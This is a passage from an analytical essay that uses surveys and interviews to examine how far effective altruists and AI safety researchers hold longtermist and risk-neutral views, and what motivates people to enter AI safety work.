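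These 24 show that a high rating for AI risk is a poor test of whether someone accepts the philosophy critics have in mind. They may not be motivated by danger to people alive today, however. Some may be longtermists in the weaker sense, and others may have worried about ways AI could harm society without killing anyone.

### Is AI risk a longtermist cause?

In their analysis of the 2022 survey, Elsey and Moss classed AI risk as a longtermist cause, along with biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and a residual category. They classed global poverty and mental health as "neartermist", and left animal welfare and climate change out of both groups. 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause and 47% to at least one neartermist cause. About a quarter gave it to both, 38% to a longtermist cause but no neartermist one, and 21% to a neartermist cause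 but no longtermist one.

The gap was widest among people who described themselves as considerably or highly engaged with effective altruism. Of these, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged respondents. Highly engaged people were also more likely to endorse longtermism, risk neutrality and long shots. One commenter, Grayden, objected that the engagement measure favours people who work directly for the movement, so someone equally committed to global health but employed elsewhere would seem less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement differed from commitment, but said that other measures gave the same pattern. Even people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a share of their income, leaned more towards longtermist causes than those who hadn't.

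A commenter using the name JWS warned against reading the 64% as the proportion of effective altruists who are longtermists, arguing that longtermism is a justification for working on certain causes, not a property of the causes themselves. Someone may fear nuclear war for the sake of people alive today, and someone else may support economic growth in poor countries because its benefits compound over centuries. Moss replied that the report acknowledged this in a footnote and that the labels were established shorthand for causes whose supporters overlap. JWS still thought the labels harmful because readers would take them literally.

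The survey's results support the warning. While 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, only 46% agreed with the statement on longtermism. At least 17% of respondents therefore gave a longtermist cause their highest rating without agreeing with the statement, and they make up more than a quarter of those who rated such a cause highest.

Rethink Priorities dropped the classification in 2024, but a new question had a similar problem. Respondents divided the movement's resources among four options, one of which was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Ballan reports that they gave it 35.0% on average, compared with 36.6% for near-term causes that help humans, 24.3% for near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% for everything else. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the team averaged each option over those who answered for it.) Highly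 engaged respondents gave 38.9% to the longtermist option and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave them 29.7% and 45.8%.

A respondent might think AI could kill everyone within ten years and want to prevent that for her family's sake, without considering herself a longtermist. But the wording puts global catastrophic risks, including AI catastrophe, under "Longtermist", and she has no other obvious category to choose. She would therefore give the same answer as a colleague who cares mostly about people living tens of thousands of years from now.

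A reader called Yarrow, commenting on the 2024 report, asked whether AI risk was classified as a longtermist cause and, if so, why. It seemed to Yarrow that many effective altruists expected AI to become dangerous within ten years, and that most of them thought this was reason enough to worry, without considering people born a century later. The survey team answered that the 2024 report did not classify causes, and that people might have other reasons for supporting the causes the team had previously called longtermist. The team took seriously the possibility that supporters of AI safety were thinking of the near term, but offered two pieces of evidence against it. People who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist option as other people did, and less to the near-term ones. They were also much more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most.

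The evidence from allocations is weak. The woman in the example would have produced the same result, because the option's wording all but guarantees that people who want more spent on AI will give that option more money. The link with the statement on longtermism is better evidence, since that statement doesn't mention AI or catastrophe. It shows that longtermists are over-represented among people who prioritise AI, but not that nearly all of those people are longtermists. Yarrow's impression about what would be "enough" for them is a claim about sufficient reasons, which neither question tested.

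The allocations count against one version of the charge. A risk-neutral strong longtermist would have little reason to spend money on anything except the far future, yet highly engaged respondents allocated more than half of the movement's resources to people and animals in the near term. A strong longtermist might still do that if longtermist projects ran out of good uses for money, or if it seemed unfair to take so much from other members' causes. But few respondents gave everything to one option, so most effective altruists don't apply the argument in its extreme form when they divide a budget.

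### Do effective altruists overestimate each other's longtermism?

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, got a less longtermist result in early 2024. It surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. It recruited them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately, so they were not part of this sample.

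About 25% of the respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. About 30% viewed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes positively, and about 35% viewed it negatively. On average, respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, though most considered AI risk at least somewhat promising.

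AE Studio then had the same people predict how the community would answer. They predicted that more than 40% would want longtermist causes as the primary focus. They also expected the community to rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5, but the average rating in the sample was 3.84. If AE Studio is right, even active members of the movement overestimate how longtermist their peers are, and outside critics may well do the same.

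A member of Rethink Priorities' survey team disputed the claim that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. In Rethink Priorities' much larger samples, the most engaged people rated AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare on every measure of engagement the team used. More than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and 800 people doing direct work also put these two causes first. The team member thought that AE Studio's wording explained some of the difference, because respondents could call every cause "promising" and the word might suit a young field better than an established one. Someone who favours longtermist causes might also think that the movement shouldn't have a primary focus, and someone could dislike how the shift to longtermism came about without disliking longtermism.

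AE Studio replied that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged, that it had asked different questions, and that wording often changes the answers. It added that their answers clustered around the middle, with a slight lean towards disagreement, and did not form two camps. The company, which cares about AI risk, said it had hoped to find more support for longtermism. But it conceded that Rethink Priorities' data, with more respondents and more precise questions about resources, were a better guide to which causes people prioritise. Both sides accepted that a significant minority thought the movement had moved too far towards AI and existential risk.

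Rethink Priorities has the stronger case on cause priorities, but AE Studio's finding about a primary focus still holds, because the EA Survey did not ask about that. Many people may hold the ethical view that the far future matters most but reject the strategic view that the whole movement should concentrate on it. The 25% and the 46% are therefore not competing estimates of the same thing.

The apparent misprediction is harder to interpret. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, which includes alignment researchers, but AE Studio compared their predictions with a sample that left alignment researchers out. This omission probably lowered the measured support for longtermist causes, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To raise the figure from 25% to 40%, alignment researchers would have to make up a fifth of the community, and all of them would have to agree.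 A more serious possibility is that the sample was unusual in other ways and the predictions were about right. AE Studio observed that the predictions resembled what Rethink Priorities had found in 2020.

### Who answered the EA Survey?

We can't tell which sample is more representative because there is no list of effective altruists to compare them with. Anyone who identifies with the movement can take the EA Survey. The invitation to the 2024 edition, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, offered a prize and gave the length of the main section as about ten minutes. In *Demographics*, Rethink Priorities describes effective altruists as a hidden and fluctuating population with high non-response rates, which probably differ between groups.

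David Moss and Willem Sleegers, who wrote the demographic report on the 2024 sample, suspected that less engaged people were less likely to take part. The survey had 2,078 respondents, which a commenter calculated was about 40% fewer than in 2022. If less engaged people are underrepresented, the survey probably overstates how longtermist the wider movement is, because more engaged people tend to be more longtermist. This bias may matter less for estimating the views of effective altruists who work on AI safety, since they are presumably among the more engaged and so more likely to have responded.

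The reports on the 2022 and 2024 surveys don't give separate figures on longtermism and risk neutrality for effective altruists in AI safety, whose answers would be the most useful here. The figures for people doing direct work cover cause ratings instead, and they combine AI safety researchers with people working on malaria or factory farming. Across the whole sample, 46% endorsed longtermism. Endorsement rises with engagement and with the priority people give to AI, which suggests that it is higher among effective altruists in AI safety, but how much higher is unknown. The critics' description would be a rough generalisation if the figure were 55% and close to accurate if it were 85%. Moss and Sleegers invite readers to ask for particular results, so the figure may be available on request.

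## What do surveys of alignment researchers and AI safety leaders show?

The EA Survey misses safety researchers who have no tie to effective altruism. A few smaller surveys went directly to safety researchers and leaders, and covered personality, moral values, priorities and the odds of catastrophe. But none of the published results gives the share of researchers who are longtermists or explains why any of them took up the work. Readers have to infer motives from the other answers, and some of the inferences people have drawn do not hold up.

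### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024, alongside its survey of effective altruists, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom it recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. In its announcement, *Survey for alignment researchers*, the company promised to donate $40 per respondent to an AI safety organisation the respondent chose. When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio replied that the form had places to record such details and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

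Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report $3,720 in total donations in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which is 93 payments of $40. AE Studio paid only for respondents with current grant funding and stopped paying on 9 March, so the other 30 or so respondents presumably had no grant or answered late.

The respondents who named an employer came from 24 organisations, including the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the safety non-profits Redwood Research and METR, two universities and several training programmes. None named Google DeepMind, though respondents could leave the question blank. About 18% of the sample, or some 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more.

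AE Studio gave alignment researchers standard psychological questionnaires, then asked them to respond to statements about their field. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and most did not expect AGI within five years.

A 28-year-old who expected AGI in 15 years would be 43 when it came, so that last answer doesn't show that these researchers were worrying about the distant future. Support for a pause doesn't show it either. Someone who counts only people now alive would also accept a delay if it cut the risk of extinction enough, and many alignment researchers think the risk is large enough to justify one.

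AE Studio asked effective altruists to respond to two statements about longtermism: "I think longtermist causes should be the primary focus in effective altruism" and "I have a positive view of effective altruism's overall shift towards longtermist causes". The wording appears in the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the joint write-up of the two surveys. The write-up reports answers to these statements only for the effective altruists. AE Studio has posted the anonymised data from both surveys in an online code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, where anyone can look for items that the write-up leaves out.

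Even if the alignment researchers had rated the same two statements, their answers would not have told us much. A member of Rethink Priorities' survey team pointed out in the discussion that people's views on longtermism, their cause priorities and their opinions of the movement's shift are separate matters. An engineer with no involvement in effective altruism has no particular reason to hold a view about what its primary focus should be, whatever she thinks about future generations.

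A staff member at MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, asked AE Studio whether the effective altruists saw AI safety purely as a longtermist cause or also feared a catastrophe soon. AE Studio answered that its questions could not settle this. It could add only that most alignment researchers did not expect AGI in the next five years.

### Compassion, liberty and tradition

One of the questionnaires was a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The theory behind it is that people's moral judgements draw on a small number of separate concerns, which some people feel more strongly than others. AE Studio used a version with three of them:

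- *Compassion* covers empathy, care for the vulnerable and fairness, including the idea that people should get help according to need and not status.
- *Liberty* covers individual freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth.
- *Traditionalism* covers respect for authority, loyalty, social stability and the customs of one's community.

Alignment researchers scored high on compassion and, like the effective altruists, low on traditionalism. Their liberty scores were spread around the middle of the scale, leaning slightly towards valuing it. They scored significantly lower on compassion and significantly higher on liberty than the effective altruists did.

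Berg and colleagues think the researchers probably score high on compassion because they do this work to prevent AI catastrophes that would hurt people. This assumes the motive and then uses it to explain the score. A researcher could be compassionate and have entered the field because a friend offered her a job. The score also doesn't distinguish longtermists from others, because caring for the vulnerable is just as good a reason to protect people alive now as to protect future generations. If anything, this kind of compassion sounds closer to the usual case for malaria charities than to the one for preventing human extinction.

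The gap between the two groups may mean that altruism matters less to alignment researchers than to effective altruists, and that interest in the technical problems matters more. But about two-thirds of AE Studio's effective altruists were men, compared with 84% of its alignment researchers, and women tend to score higher than men on questions about care. Many of the effective altruists also worked on poverty or animal welfare, where one would expect to find unusually compassionate people. Either difference might produce the gap even if people in both groups chose their jobs for the same reasons.

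The low scores on traditionalism don't necessarily indicate utilitarianism, although Berg and colleagues note that traditionalism usually goes with conservatism and rule-based ethics. Someone who believes firmly in individual rights, and would never sacrifice one person for the sake of many, can also care little about authority and custom. The sample was young and mostly progressive, with only four self-described conservatives, and young progressives would probably score low on traditionalism in any line of work.

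Valuing liberty seems to affect what alignment researchers want. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict their opinions from their personality and values, and the liberty score was the most useful single predictor of whether they supported a pause. This fits poorly with the idea that they decide everything by adding up expected welfare, since in that calculation freedom matters only for its effects. Still, the model only had to do better than chance, and few people answer a questionnaire with a worked-out moral theory in mind.

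### Patience and appetite for risk

Two of AE Studio's other measures, how people value the future and how they feel about risk, might serve as proxies for the two halves of the critics' frame.

For the future, AE Studio used part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which offers people a series of choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with the formula

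V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the larger sum, D is the delay in days, V is what that sum is worth to the person today and k is the person's discount rate. Suppose someone can have $50 now or $60 in 100 days. The two are worth the same to a person whose k is 0.002, since 60 ÷ (1 + 0.002 × 100) = 50. Anyone with a lower k will wait for the $60.

More than 70% of the alignment researchers had very low discount rates. Berg and colleagues write that this "makes quite a lot of sense for rationalist longtermist thinkers" and treat it as evidence that the respondents really were alignment researchers.

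But the questionnaire measures patience about one's own money over delays of no more than about six months, while longtermism is a view about other people's welfare over centuries. Someone who saves carefully for retirement may not care at all about the year 3000, and a longtermist who is behind on rent may sensibly take the $50 now. People who have comfortable incomes and understand interest rates will also tend to wait, and many technical researchers presumably fit that description.

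The formula also fails over the timescales that longtermists have in mind. Someone with a k of 0.002, who is patient enough to be indifferent in the example, would value a benefit in 100 years at 1/74 of the same benefit today, and a benefit in 1,000 years at less than 1/700. No longtermist would accept those figures as the worth of future people.

AE Studio found one link between patience and research interests. Respondents who discounted the future more were slightly more likely to favour theoretical alignment work, even though such work usually takes longest to pay off. Berg and colleagues suggest that these people may feel less urgency about alignment. The correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and comparing this many variables will produce a few such correlations by chance.

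AE Studio measured risk-taking with the General Risk Propensity Scale, on which people rate how much they enjoy and seek out risks in their own lives. Fewer than 15% of alignment researchers scored as strong risk-takers, and overall they leaned slightly towards caution. Defenders of the field could cite this against critics who describe people willing to bet everything on tiny probabilities.

That inference would be as bad as the one about money. Risk neutrality is a rule for ranking options, and people can follow it without being adventurous. A grant-maker who won't ride a motorcycle may fund ten projects that will probably fail because she expects the eleventh to make up for them. A keen rock climber may give only to charities backed by randomised trials. The EA Survey's statement on risk neutrality is much closer to what critics mean, but AE Studio has reported nothing similar for alignment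 researchers.

Berg and colleagues also suggest that a heightened sensitivity to negative emotion and an aversion to risk "may be part of what motivates interest in AI safety". Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. If the suggestion is right, some of them do the work because they are frightened, and people can be frightened of AI without thinking about the far future. But the comparison group was the sample from the paper that validated the personality scales. A comparison with other machine-learning researchers of the same age would better show what draws people to safety work in particular.

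Respondents came closest to discussing motives in an optional question that asked them to describe the typical alignment researcher. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the answers, then published a digest of that summary. According to the digest, alignment researchers see themselves as unusually able and technically skilled, and as combining "pragmatic altruism" with ambition and intrinsic motivation. Researchers therefore seem to think their colleagues have mixed motives, which is believable. But respondents were describing a typical colleague rather than themselves, and the summarising and editing may have changed what they meant.

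Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the popular topics because progress on them is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. This guess doesn't explain why researchers chose safety in the first place, but it is a reminder that even committed longtermists have to publish papers and find jobs.

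### Did AE Studio reach the right people?

The most serious objection to the survey came from a LessWrong reader who started filling it in and gave up. He expected the respondents to be mostly junior, less involved in the field than the label "alignment researcher" suggests, and often not fully employed in it. He thought the "leaders" probably ran small, informal organisations, and that many established researchers would be unwilling to answer candidly, or at all, because the survey came from a for-profit company that was new to the field.

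AE Studio replied that his expectations while taking the survey were not evidence about who ended up in it. It cited the list of organisations, and added that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. A $40 donation for 15 minutes' work came to $160 an hour, it argued, which should have been worth even a senior researcher's time. (One respondent who answered the optional questions took 30 minutes, which halves the rate.)

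The reply shows that most respondents were doing real alignment work, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that they were junior. An organisation appears on the list if a single person from it took part, and that person could have been an intern. If 75% had more than a year's experience and 40% had two years or more, then about 60% had less than two years. That may be roughly representative of a field that was growing quickly in 2024, but it means the results reveal little about the people who set research agendas.

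Another respondent said he saw the link in a chat group for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and filled in the survey largely to earn the camp $40. He wasn't sure he had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to the camp, although only 7 respondents explicitly said they were involved with it. AE Studio thought the camp's public appeal for funds might explain its popularity, which seems plausible.

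The same respondent used AE Studio's online tool to split the sample and found that around 55% of those who had published an alignment paper supported a pause, compared with around 75% of those who had not. AE Studio maintained that its key results held up when it filtered the data in various ways, and a majority of both groups did support a pause. But the 20-point gap means that the exact figures can depend a good deal on how many newcomers took part.

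For longtermism, how the survey recruited respondents probably matters more than how senior they were. Researchers who don't read LessWrong or the EA Forum, where people have argued about the far future for well over a decade, were unlikely to come across the survey. The offer of a donation to a safety charity also appeals most to people who already care about such charities. Both would tend to make alignment researchers look more altruistic, and closer to effective altruism, than they are. If AE Studio had asked this sample about longtermism, the figure would probably have been too high for the field as a whole. The large number of newcomers might have lowered it somewhat, since less engaged effective altruists are less longtermist, but a researcher can be new to the job without being less committed to the movement.

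### The leaders who met in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk. Before the 2026 event, in February, the organisers surveyed the people due to attend. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
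|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

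Given estimates like these, a leader could think the work worthwhile without valuing the far future. Spending $100 million breaks even on present lives alone if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by 2.5 in a million. If the median leader's 25% were entirely a risk of extinction, the money would need to remove only one part in 100,000 of that risk. However, the question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment might not even make the future bad.

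Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more specific in the online discussion of the results, putting the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living and had a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying these gives each person alive today a chance of about 17% of dying as a result, and humanity a chance of about 9% of dying out, although the 25% covers extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover. We can't infer a person's motive from these estimates, because someone who believed them could be working to save himself, his friends, everyone now alive or everyone who might ever live.

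The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The highest score, +0.78, went to AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for it. "Better futures", work on how good the future will be if humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the danger most people associate with AI safety, scored −0.14.

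The result for better futures is the best hint of longtermism in any of these surveys, because people who care only about the present generation would have less reason to think about how good a surviving civilisation might eventually become. Fear of a permanent dictatorship also hints at longtermism, though less clearly. Most of the victims would be people not yet born, but the dictatorship would also be terrible for the people living under it in 2040, and plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism fear dictatorship.

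The scores also measure what leaders think should change, not what they think matters most. A leader might consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still believe that it already gets enough of the community's attention. One respondent said that all the problems deserved much more support, and that their scores mainly reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public could understand it more easily.

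Nearly all of the slight preference for spending less on misaligned AI came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. This split could reflect either near-term or longtermist concern. The date of a catastrophe matters much more to people who want to protect those now alive than to people thinking about the next million years. But a longtermist who expects AGI in 2030 also has good reason to deal with it first, and one who expects it in 2040 can work on other problems in the meantime.

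Respondents then chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while only 15% picked technical safety research. This is a practical judgement about where more money and staff would help, and people could make it while hoping to benefit almost any group.

### A single cluster?

One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a set of ideas he associated with effective altruism and with two offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers had also put memos by prominent members of the group on the reading list, and several widely read ones argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. In his view, polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the results as the views of AI safety leaders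 amounted to an echo chamber. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

An organiser agreed that the description was fair for an event about existential risk, but disputed how much the memos had influenced people. He said that the reading list had followed attendees' votes after the first few days, and that memos about takeover by humans had been popular. He also thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though he admitted he didn't have complete data on this.

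Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point, because several groups that care about existential risk do not belong to that cluster. He listed the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of these groups had decent representation.

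The memos could have raised the score for AI-enabled human takeover, since they promoted that subject. They are less likely to have changed the probability estimates, because people in this field have usually thought about those for years. The choice of guests, however, affects all the results. People who think AGI is a century away, or that the danger is small, rarely become leaders in AI safety, and researchers who study present-day harms from AI are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. An event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism will also attract people close to the movement. So if the support for better futures reflects longtermism, it probably overstates how common longtermism is among leaders of safety organisations in general.

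### Two older expert surveys

Before 2024, surveys of the field were almost entirely about probabilities. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The typical respondent put half of the probability on AI systems that escape human control, and the rest on war, deliberate misuse and other causes. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers could not show how worried respondents were or whom they were worried for.

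Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people in May 2021 and got 44 replies. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports median estimates of a 20% chance of a drastic loss from too little technical safety research and a 30% chance of one from AI systems that don't do what their users intended.

Bensinger defined the loss in terms that longtermists often use, asking how likely it was that the future's "overall value" would be far lower than it could have been. One respondent found this confusing, because a future far better than the present might still fall drastically short of what was possible. Cremer and Kemp criticised Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe on similar grounds. Bensinger's choice of measure gives some indication of how people at MIRI and similar organisations talked in 2021. But respondents could answer the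 question without agreeing that the measure was the right one, and some evidently didn't much like it.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from insufficient research above 10%. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations did. He thought that opinion had partly shifted since then, and that his prediction may have been wrong to begin with. Even an insider can evidently misjudge how dangerous his colleagues think AI is, which is a reason not to rely on anyone's impression of how many of them are longtermists.

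He also warned that respondents might have shaded their answers towards his own well-known pessimism. Respondents could also feel pressure to sound less pessimistic. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the EA Forum copy of his post, recalled feeling uneasy about the August 2020 survey. They had given 65% to things they expected respected effective altruists to give 10%, and worried about making the community look weird, but gave their true estimates anyway. Similar worries would probably affect answers to a question about whether the far future matters most, particularly now that longtermism has so many public critics.

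### Recent surveys that come closer to values

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small organisation that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, asked about values more directly in *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026). It asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), then invited anyone on the EA Forum to rate the same statements and one more.

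One statement was that work on s-risks, the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. The panel leaned towards agreeing, with an average of +1.2, while forum users averaged -1.2. Howie Lempel pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more had a particular interest in suffering. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of core alignment researchers worked on such things. CaML agreed to make this clearer.

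Forum users were the larger group, but they too had chosen to take part, and most of the recruiting was on a site for effective altruists, though CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog. Votes on the statement also don't show who is a longtermist. A voter who put extinction ahead of astronomical suffering might have been thinking of trillions of future lives or of her own children, or might have thought that nobody knows how to make progress on s-risks. Several comments on the polls expressed that last view.

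Surveys of people in training would avoid some of these problems, but MATS, which trains such people, has concentrated on careers. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a survey of 123 former fellows in the third quarter of 2025, which asked about their jobs, funding, publications and how the fellowship had helped them. Participation was voluntary, and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. In the last quarter of that year, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lacked senior people who could supervise newcomers.

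MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and knows who they are, so it could calculate a response rate and compare those who answered with those who did not. This isn't possible with any of the forum surveys. MATS could also add the EA Survey's statements on longtermism and risk neutrality to its next questionnaire, which would take each fellow about a minute to answer.

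## What reasons do people give for entering AI safety work?

Training programmes and careers organisations have surveyed several hundred people who were entering AI safety or considering it, and researchers have interviewed others who already work in the field. They mostly asked what people believed, what help they needed or what they planned to do next. Few asked why people chose the field, and most of the answers are not public. The public evidence is largely individual remarks, which can show that some people have a certain motive but not how many.

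### Surveys of people entering the field

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people start careers in the field, ran a survey open to anyone interested in AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares what 89 respondents from industry and 31 from academia said would help them. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value", presumably meaning credentials that impress employers.

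These answers are about needs, and people with different motives can need the same things. A programmer who fears for her children and one who is bored with advertising software would both ask for help finding a job. AI Safety Support also asked people why they did *not* work on AI safety. For an organisation trying to remove obstacles, those answers are more useful than a list of motives.

A former staff member added that most respondents had never dealt with the organisation before, and estimated, based on when the answers arrived, that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Many were therefore interested members of the public, whose motives might differ from those of working researchers.

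AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course for newcomers, asked respondents what they planned to do next. Most of the 61 planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many intended to read more or pursue a degree, and only two said they would seek funding.

A feedback form from the course's summer 2021 round came closer to measuring why people enter the field. Of the 168 participants, 83 returned it. About 42% of respondents had become more worried about AI during the course, 5% had become less worried and 49% had not changed their minds. On average, respondents also reported a 10% increase in the likelihood that they would pursue a career in the field. The course evidently affected many of them in ways other than making them more worried. One wrote that AI safety now looked like a real research programme rather than a Terminator film. Another, who had considered the field on and off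 for five years, decided against it because it didn't match their interests, though they may still have cared a great deal about the danger.

In a comment on the analysis, the organisers of the Alignment Jams, short research competitions on AI safety, described a survey that asked a more direct question. It was an in-depth survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk, which they summed up as "what converted you". The analysis doesn't include the results, which the organisers offered to share privately in anonymised form.

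Even if those results were public, they would be better evidence about belief than about motive. The word "converted" implies that an argument persuaded someone to join, which leaves little room for a person who joined because a friend was hiring. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the same problem. It covers AI experts' reactions to arguments for safety, and most of those reactions came from people who hadn't entered the field.

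MATS probably has by far the largest set of statements about motive. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and that the first stage of the application asked for their background, experience and motivation. It does not break down their answers. Someone could sort the statements by the reasons they mention, although fellowship applicants have good reason to mention some motives and leave out others.

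### What interviewers asked instead

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous and discussed their responses. Most of the researchers did not work on safety, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some said the problem was important and that they would work on it, or had already tried. Others felt unqualified to work on it, or thought the field needed more literature first.

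Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, reached compatible conclusions after talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety. He advised people to explain it without trying to convert anyone, and found that papers the academic community had already accepted were especially helpful. If he is right, some academics need to see the subject as respectable before they will consider it, whatever they think about future generations.

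*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, but none of the standard questions were about why they had chosen the work. The interviewer asked instead what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Seven interviewees accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

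Most interviewees understood "existential catastrophe" in Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, though using that definition doesn't make them longtermists. A few objected to the project's aim because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact (accounts of how their work is supposed to help). That attitude is in some tension with the idea that safety researchers choose everything they do by its expected value, though someone might make the calculation once and then prefer to focus on the work.

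The interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but everyone selected was at least partly persuaded that AI posed an existential risk. No one from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore cover a range of views within one part of the field. They would have been a good opportunity to ask about motives.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly wanted to find out how these researchers regard studies with human participants, and what encourages or discourages their use. The questionnaire has no question about why the researchers entered the field.

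Respondents rated how likely it was that each harm had already appeared, and these imminence scores averaged 1.26 for human extinction and 3.07 for biased decisions by AI systems. The low score for extinction doesn't show that respondents are longtermists who see it as a problem for the distant future, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone in 2030 would also have given a low answer.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews held in August and September 2025 with a group that included at least seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. These researchers would be well placed to explain how concern about danger, interest in the technology and high salaries combine in one career, but the interviews were about whether and how quickly AI would automate AI research.

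One reason interviewers neglect motives is lack of time. The interview guide for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics professionals, originally opened with questions about their backgrounds, including what worried them most and which people, texts or media had influenced their thinking. The interviewers dropped this section to leave more time for how these professionals worked and what they achieved. The dropped questions would suit a study of AI safety researchers well.

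### The reasons people mention

A poster on the EA Forum asked people working on AI safety and other existential risks what emotionally motivated them, and suggested curiosity, deeply felt concern about consequences, and social motives such as status as possible answers. A handful of people replied. One put their motivation at 5% consequences, 45% intellectual curiosity and 50% status, but said they were "sort of joking".

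The same person then said, more seriously, that they told themselves the research was important, but on an ordinary day they just thought that they had decided to do it and should get to work. They thought about what was at stake, and about how people they respected considered the work important, only when they became very unmotivated. Concern about the consequences might well have led this person into the field, even though it had little to do with what motivated them on a typical day.

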